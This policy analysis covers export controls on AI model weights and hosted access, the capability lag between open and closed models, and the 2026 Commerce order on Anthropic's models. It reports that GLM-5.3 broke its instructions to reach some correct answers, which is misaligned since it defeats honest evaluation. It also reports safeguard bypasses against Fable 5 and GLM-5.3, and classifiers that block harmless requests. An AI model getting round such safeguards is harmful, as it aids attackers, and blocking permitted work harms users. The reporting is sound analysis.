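On one reading, DeepSeek destroyed the rationale for controlling weights. Soon after BIS issued its rule, the Chinese company released a free model that it claimed was as good as OpenAI's best reasoning model. The model was trained with a small fraction of the computation that would have brought it under the rule's controls. An adversary no longer had to steal weights to get an advanced model. Each new release has strengthened this argument, and the MIT license makes the models' availability permanent.

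On the other reading, DeepSeek is a capable follower. It trained V3 on American-designed chips, may have learned from American models, and by CAISI's measure was eight months behind in 2026 despite its efficiency. Its chip shortage may explain both the efficiency and the gap, although the evidence is indirect. A company with fewer chips has more reason to economise, but V4-Pro's small training budget could also have been a choice.

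The follower reading fits the test results better, especially in cyber, where V4-Pro was furthest behind and where BIS had some of its strongest reasons for control. However, it does not justify the diffusion rule. If followers take months to catch up, a control on weights can protect each American model for only months, and officials have to measure the gap in the abilities that concern them. A threshold of 10^26 operations could neither protect the models nor measure the gap once a follower had found a way to train with fewer operations.

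### DeepSeek's own release test

In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that resembles BIS's exemption but applies to its own releases. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

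DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open one in a given area under standard procedures, presumably because it would add little to what attackers already have. If a model matches or beats the best open model but not the best closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its external safeguards and get approval from an internal ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after documenting a sufficient margin of safety.

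This is a better test than Note 2 in one respect, because DeepSeek compares actual abilities in each dangerous area. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment rather than fixed limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

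If DeepSeek keeps to this policy, foreign availability will depend partly on decisions by a Chinese company's committee. The policy could delay or prevent the publication of a model that matches the leading American ones, the kind of release that would most undermine a US control on weights. But the standard changes as other models improve, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones available through an API. A stronger American release can therefore shift the same DeepSeek model from the strictest category to the middle one and make its weights easier to publish.

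## Qwen, Kimi and the measured gap between open and closed models

DeepSeek's committee can delay the release of DeepSeek's weights but has no authority over the other Chinese companies that publish theirs. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. A President who used the override to keep a control on American weights would have to negotiate an end to publication by all of these companies, because any one that kept publishing could defeat the effort.

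### What Alibaba and Moonshot publish

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks who can get each model and estimates how much computation went into training it. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. These are some of its entries up to May 2026:

| Model | Released | Access | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open, restricted use | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
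| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | API only | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open, restricted use | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | API only | No estimate | 149.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 |

The open-weight models for which Epoch has estimates took less than 6 percent of the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations to train. Even Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion weights, took 15 percent, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. The early Kimi models probably still counted as "published" under the EAR despite their restrictions, because that status depends on whether people may pass the file on, not on how they may use it.

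Moonshot has released new Kimi weights every two to four months since July 2025, and it still publishes its best model. Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, 2026, and has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro by October 23 and posted the weights in early November on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

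Alibaba releases weights less consistently. It published Qwen3-235B but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. On July 19, 2026, it previewed Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, which Tunguz counted among a coming flurry of open releases. Alibaba controls access to its hosted models, so they are not available to everyone as Kimi is.

### Why companies use Chinese models

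In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, lists several practical advantages of these models for businesses. A company can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and build on it knowing that the developer cannot change or discontinue it.

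The Chinese models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on cyber tasks that both models always solved.

Some users also choose open-weight models because closed ones refuse to help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on leading American models interfered with the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

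These advantages make the models plausible substitutes for American ones in ordinary business work, but a model good enough for a company's programmers may still be unable to break into a well-defended network.

### The lag in general ability

In the newest estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

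The lag is shortest on the day a model is released and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release. If K3's weights came out on July 27 as planned, and nobody published a stronger model before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have reached 194 days on November 3. Officials can use the lag at release to see how soon an adversary can first download something as good as a given American model, and the running lag to see how far the newest American models are ahead of what the adversary already has.

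Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For every day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

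"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Officials deciding whether to lift a control could reasonably use either figure, depending on whether they thought the exporter or the government should bear the uncertainty.

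The choice of tests matters as much as the statistics. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's main index. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The two estimates of the gap differ by more than two and a half months.

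Benchmark tuning probably explains part of this. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's findings, reports that they lagged closed models by about seven months on Epoch's own test, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The test covers only one narrow skill, but the result is consistent with this explanation.

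Raschka and Epoch also leave out closed models that developers have not released. Suppose an American company finishes a model three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it 64 days after sales begin. The public lag is about two months, but the company was about five months ahead. The difference matters for export controls because a thief could steal the weights before release, though it matters less to a customer like the Brazilian bank, which cannot use an unreleased model.

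CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking is less precise. CAISI found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones, and that it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

### The lag in cyber ability

A control meant to prevent cyberattacks should depend on the lag in cyber ability. Barry measured this lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), using a cyber-specific version of the ECI. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can create exploits (working attacks on a software flaw).

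Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, with a score of 160. It was just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Six to seven months is the running lag, however, and the lag at GLM-5.3's release was only four to five months. Z.ai published the model's weights in August, and the first closed models to score above 160 came out in April.

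Anthropic reached a similar figure by a different method. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They also used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open releases look dangerous, but CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

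The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gives the clearest comparison with the best closed models at the time. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Another used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability.

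| Test | Open-weight model | Its result | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Epoch's cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | 160 | 171 |

K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on average. K3's single complete attack suggests that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to break into. The security company Irregular reached much the same view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its tests, K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 but produced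 no verified solutions on the hardest set.

Open-weight models seem closer to closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, which Axios reported, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. Z.ai had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks, so its CyberGym score may overstate its wider ability. High scores can also result from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions to get some of its answers.

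Before it tested K3, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months at release. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind, although UK AISI trusts that figure less because it comes from fewer tests. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest advances UK AISI had seen.

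In June, the cyber lag was shorter than the general one by CAISI's measure, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. By autumn, the cyber lag was probably longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability at release, while GLM-5.3 had taken four to five months to reach April's level in cyber. The most likely reason for the change is that exploit construction advanced that spring, and general benchmarks hardly test it.

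The two lags also come from different models. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An official who looked only for the best general model would have picked K3.1 Pro and might have missed the more dangerous GLM-5.3. Someone with K3.1 Pro's weights could also train some of the hacking skill back in.

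Lag also depends on how much an attacker spends. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* ranks models by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. GLM-5, from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the leading models. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long.

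OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks of 3.1 hours at first, and 10.5 hours when the testers let it retry its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens. At the same rate of doubling, that improvement equals ten months of progress. The retry exaggerates the effect, and an open-weight model might gain less from a bigger budget. Even so, a well-funded attacker using a slightly older open model may be nearly as dangerous as a poorly funded one using the newest closed model.

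### The lead-time argument

UK AISI thinks the lag matters partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic acted on this idea in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Suppose an American company builds a closed-weight model that can exploit flaws no earlier model could. Defenders get access to it immediately and need P months to find and patch those flaws. An equally capable open-weight model appears after L months. If attackers get the closed model's weights on the first day, defenders are exposed for the full P months. If a control keeps those weights from attackers until the open model appears, defenders are exposed for P − L months, or not at all if P is shorter than L.

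The measured cyber lag at release is about five months. A shorter lag of two months is plausible, since K3.1 Pro needed only 64 days to match a closed model in general ability. The values of P here are illustrative:

| Time needed to patch (P) | Exposure without the control | Exposure if L = 5 | Exposure if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None | None |
| 4 months | 4 months | None | 2 months |
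| 9 months | 9 months | 4 months | 7 months |

A control can protect defenders completely only if P is shorter than L. When P is longer, the control still shortens their exposure by L months. Five months less exposure for a slow hospital could prevent a lot of harm, but if L falls from five months to two, the hospital loses three months of that protection.

The argument assumes that the control makes a difference, but it adds nothing if the company would have kept its weights safe anyway. If attackers had a one in ten chance of getting the weights on the first day without the control, and the control eliminated that chance, the hospital's expected benefit with L = 5 is only half a month.

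### How long patching takes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an encouraging case. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and the company's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. On this evidence, P might be as short as a month for a well-funded organisation that can update its users' software automatically.

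*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, which scores lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's own index. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and on the most recent versions it also needed a flaw that Mozilla did not know about. Mozilla has since fixed that flaw, which should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

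P therefore has to include the time it takes users to install an update, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Anthropic had already shown this with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours for each version. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, so if Mozilla publishes a fix just after one update, an attacker who needs two days could have up to five days before the next. Attackers get a new chance like this with every fix, however long the original lag was. A head start is still useful if companies use it to learn to deliver updates faster, as well as to clear old bugs.

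*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October". Lambert took the strain on security staff as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but the strain also suggests that for much of the world's software, P is longer than the six months since Mythos Preview appeared.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to restrict such abilities to trustworthy users. This was premature. In UK AISI's results, the best open-weight model of that month only matched closed models from February or earlier, and in July K3 did not take full control of any ExploitBench target. Defenders had a few more months, which were worth having by the arithmetic above. Uren's argument was much stronger by the end of August.

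### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats all defenders as starting work on the first day, but some cannot. The Brazilian bank needs a capable model to begin, and if it has neither the American weights nor hosted access, it must wait for the same open release as the attackers. It then starts L months late and is exposed for all of P unless its software suppliers have already done the work. A control on weights therefore protects such a bank much better if the American developer still sells it hosted access.

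Attackers do not have to wait for L to pass if they can use a hosted model, which a control on weights does not cover, or steal the weights. A license requirement can reduce the number of places where weights are stored, but it does not stop someone from breaking into the developer's own servers.

An attacker needs chips to run open weights, which might lengthen L. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the leading ones, so an attacker with only a home computer would be further behind.

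But attackers who don't own the necessary hardware can rent it. Ament and colleagues paid companies that host GLM-5.3, and although they described the work as a security exercise, none of those companies' safeguards stopped them. Computing cost $1,000 for each Firefox version, which would deter few criminal groups. Chips are a more serious limit for a government that wants to attack thousands of targets at once.

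## The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's models

Export controls on model weights do not stop an attacker from using a hosted model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to prevent such use of two of Anthropic's models by requiring a license before any foreign person could use them. The requirement lasted 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

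### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers screen conversations for dangerous cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. The US government had helped test the safeguards before the release. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

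Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about unauthorized Chinese access also contributed to the decision.

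Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license to export or transfer the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered a customer in Toronto, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

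In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and included foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from July 1. At that point, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, would regain access to Mythos 5.

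### A requirement for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, and Commerce does not invite public comment or publish the letter. This one became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16.

Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, those letters concerned specific customers. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it applied to every foreign person.

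Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used the second power before.

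The military intelligence ground is an awkward basis for a worldwide requirement. Commerce could argue that a Chinese officer might open an account through Germany without Anthropic noticing, but an officer could do the same with almost any online service. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The interim control ground raises a procedural problem. PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* notes that the process for identifying technologies under section 4817 must include public notice and comment. The power to impose interim controls seems to cover only technologies identified through that process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and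 had not needed to. He was describing how BIS handles "is informed" letters generally, so his testimony does not settle what section 4817 requires.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the capabilities that concern it and add models that have them to the Commerce Control List under 0Y521, a holding category for items that no other entry covers. Every developer would then know which models needed a license. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that Commerce acted without published criteria against a company the administration already disfavoured. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models.

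### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce can require a license only if something is being exported or transferred. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The model weights fit export control law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad sends a prompt. Controlling the weights would therefore affect hardly any customers, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

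The models' answers could count as technology, which the 2018 Act defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Working attack code might qualify if it helped someone build or use a controlled item. But Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any type of answer, and identified no controlled items that the answers would help with. This theory also seems to justify blocking only the dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers were already meant to block.

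The remaining possible basis for the requirement is remote access itself, but this conflicts with Commerce's past statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

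The best reply is probably that selling a foreign laboratory access to Claude may transfer much of what makes Claude valuable, if the laboratory can train its own model on Claude's answers (distillation). A Harvard Law Review piece compares this to giving someone object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with difficulty, recover the source code from object code, yet the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

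The comparison is imperfect, since distillation works well enough that developers do it routinely. But a laboratory that distills Claude gets a new model with some of Claude's abilities, without seeing Claude's weights or code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* says officials increasingly worry that access to advanced AI may be a strategically significant technology transfer. That concern may be a good reason for Congress to change the law, but treating access as a transfer is a weak reading of the regulations as they stood.

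Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful because users could query Fable 5 but could not copy or share it. The exclusion would have applied if Anthropic had posted the weights publicly, so Commerce had a stronger legal claim over a model with safeguards than over one that anyone could download and modify.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the question, which left little for a court to undo.

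### The closest foreign model on June 12

The best-documented foreign candidate on the day of the letter was DeepSeek's V4-Pro, published in April. On short cyber tasks, UK AISI found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from late November, so it was about six and a half months behind by June 12. On a simulated attack against a company network, it did worse than a Claude model that was by then more than eight months old. A week before the letter, a senior UK AISI official estimated that open models might be five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

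Z.ai published the stronger GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the letter. CAISI compared it with several American models after turning off the extra safeguards on the closed ones. The exploit score is the percentage of steps towards a full takeover that a model completed on ExploitBench, and the challenge score is the percentage of capture-the-flag challenges it solved.

| Model | Access in June 2026 | Exploit score | Challenge score |
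|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open weights | Not tested | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights from June 16 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | Hosted, selected partners | 57% | 66% |

Mythos 5 is not in the table, but Anthropic says it can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits. If Anthropic's claim is correct, no published foreign model came close to Mythos 5's abilities in June.

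But Fable 5's users were not supposed to have those abilities, so the relevant comparison is between other models and what a user could get from Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic made this comparison using Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. The report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

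Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with the report could check it. Uren wrote on June 26 that Kimi K2.7 Code had come out the week before. If so, it was not yet available on June 12. Still, if Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration, an older open-weight model probably could too.

Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon, but the government has not published evidence for this. Anthropic says Commerce's testers at CAISI tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On the public evidence, the bypass gave foreigners little they could not get elsewhere.

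### Whether anyone had to check

Anthropic argued from the start that other available models could easily produce the same results. According to Fortune (2026), it told officials this on June 12, before the letter arrived, but did not persuade them. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, named GPT-5.5 as an example. Anthropic did not name a Chinese model until June 30, when the controls were already ending.

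GPT-5.5 would not have counted under the legal test for foreign availability because its developer, OpenAI, is American, but a foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to it immediately. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were necessary, the government should have applied them to many other models with similar abilities. This is a better objection to the order than foreign availability in the legal sense, because the strongest substitutes were American models that Commerce had not restricted.

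Four House members from both parties raised foreign models indirectly in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether Commerce had evaluated them all against the same standard. They asked for an answer by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published one, although CAISI's July 8 report on GLM-5.2 provides a partial answer.

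Commerce probably did not have to make a formal finding. Part 768 depends on an item's entry on the Commerce Control List, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had none. The procedure would also have been too slow for a control that lasted less than three weeks.

Section 4817 is more relevant because its process requires agencies to consider foreign progress. If Commerce needed to complete that process before using the interim power, it should have considered DeepSeek and Z.ai first. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he did not say whether anyone had compared the model with foreign ones.

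### What the order protected and what it cost

A government gains the most from an export control while adversaries have no equivalent model, and in June they had no equivalent to Mythos 5. A foreign intelligence service with access to it could have attacked targets that it could not have attacked with V4-Pro. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case in similar terms, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

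Acting first and investigating later is also more reasonable for a hosted model than for published weights. Because Anthropic controlled the servers, the order cut off users' access to the models, and Commerce could restore that access if it had overreacted.

These arguments support the control on Mythos 5 much better than the one on Fable 5. Even for Mythos 5, the Amazon report was a poor reason to act, because Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards by design. Concern about unauthorized Chinese access would have been a better reason, but the right response to it was to check who the partners were, as Commerce did on June 26, rather than to cut off all foreigners at once. The order also did not cover Mythos Preview, although that model was much better than any open-weight model at building exploits.

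Much of the harm fell on defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes more than a hundred technology and security executives complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". American infrastructure companies lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, roughly a tenth of their head start if defenders had about five months before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. Allies lost more, since the June 26 exemption was for American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted some allies' cyber capabilities.

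Chinese developers meanwhile kept publishing model weights. Commerce had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but GLM-5.2 needed no workaround for some of the same work. CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks, and it refused none. Much ordinary hacking does not even require building exploits. Uren describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks a locally run Qwen model would now do as well.

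The order probably did only a limited amount to push customers towards Chinese models. A bank that lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, which beat GLM-5.2 on both of CAISI's cyber tests, and Glasswing partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview. The more lasting damage was to confidence in American services. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the order shook trust around the world that top American AI systems would stay available. A foreign company that builds its products on a hosted American model now knows it can lose access overnight because of a single letter, which is a reason to choose an open-weight model even if it is somewhat worse.

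### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary customers.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick's letter of June 30 records three broader commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also promised to tell the government quickly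 about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the requirement because it was satisfied with Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). None of this depended on what was available abroad, and Commerce would presumably have wanted the same safeguards and cooperation even if a Chinese company had published an equally good model that week.

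The episode also affected other developers. A June 2 executive order had created a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

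## China's October 2026 draft controls on model weights

Kessler's tools work on American companies but cannot stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model. The Chinese government can stop them, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would require a license for some releases.

In Announcement No. 48 of October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a license for restricted ones. The public had until November 15 to comment, and the announcement set no date for the final list.

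### Three tests for large models

The detailed thresholds are in an annex, which *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) summarises in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. The ministries would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft controls would also restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a legal grade of sensitive information, and prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the higher grade. Other entries cover AI agents and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

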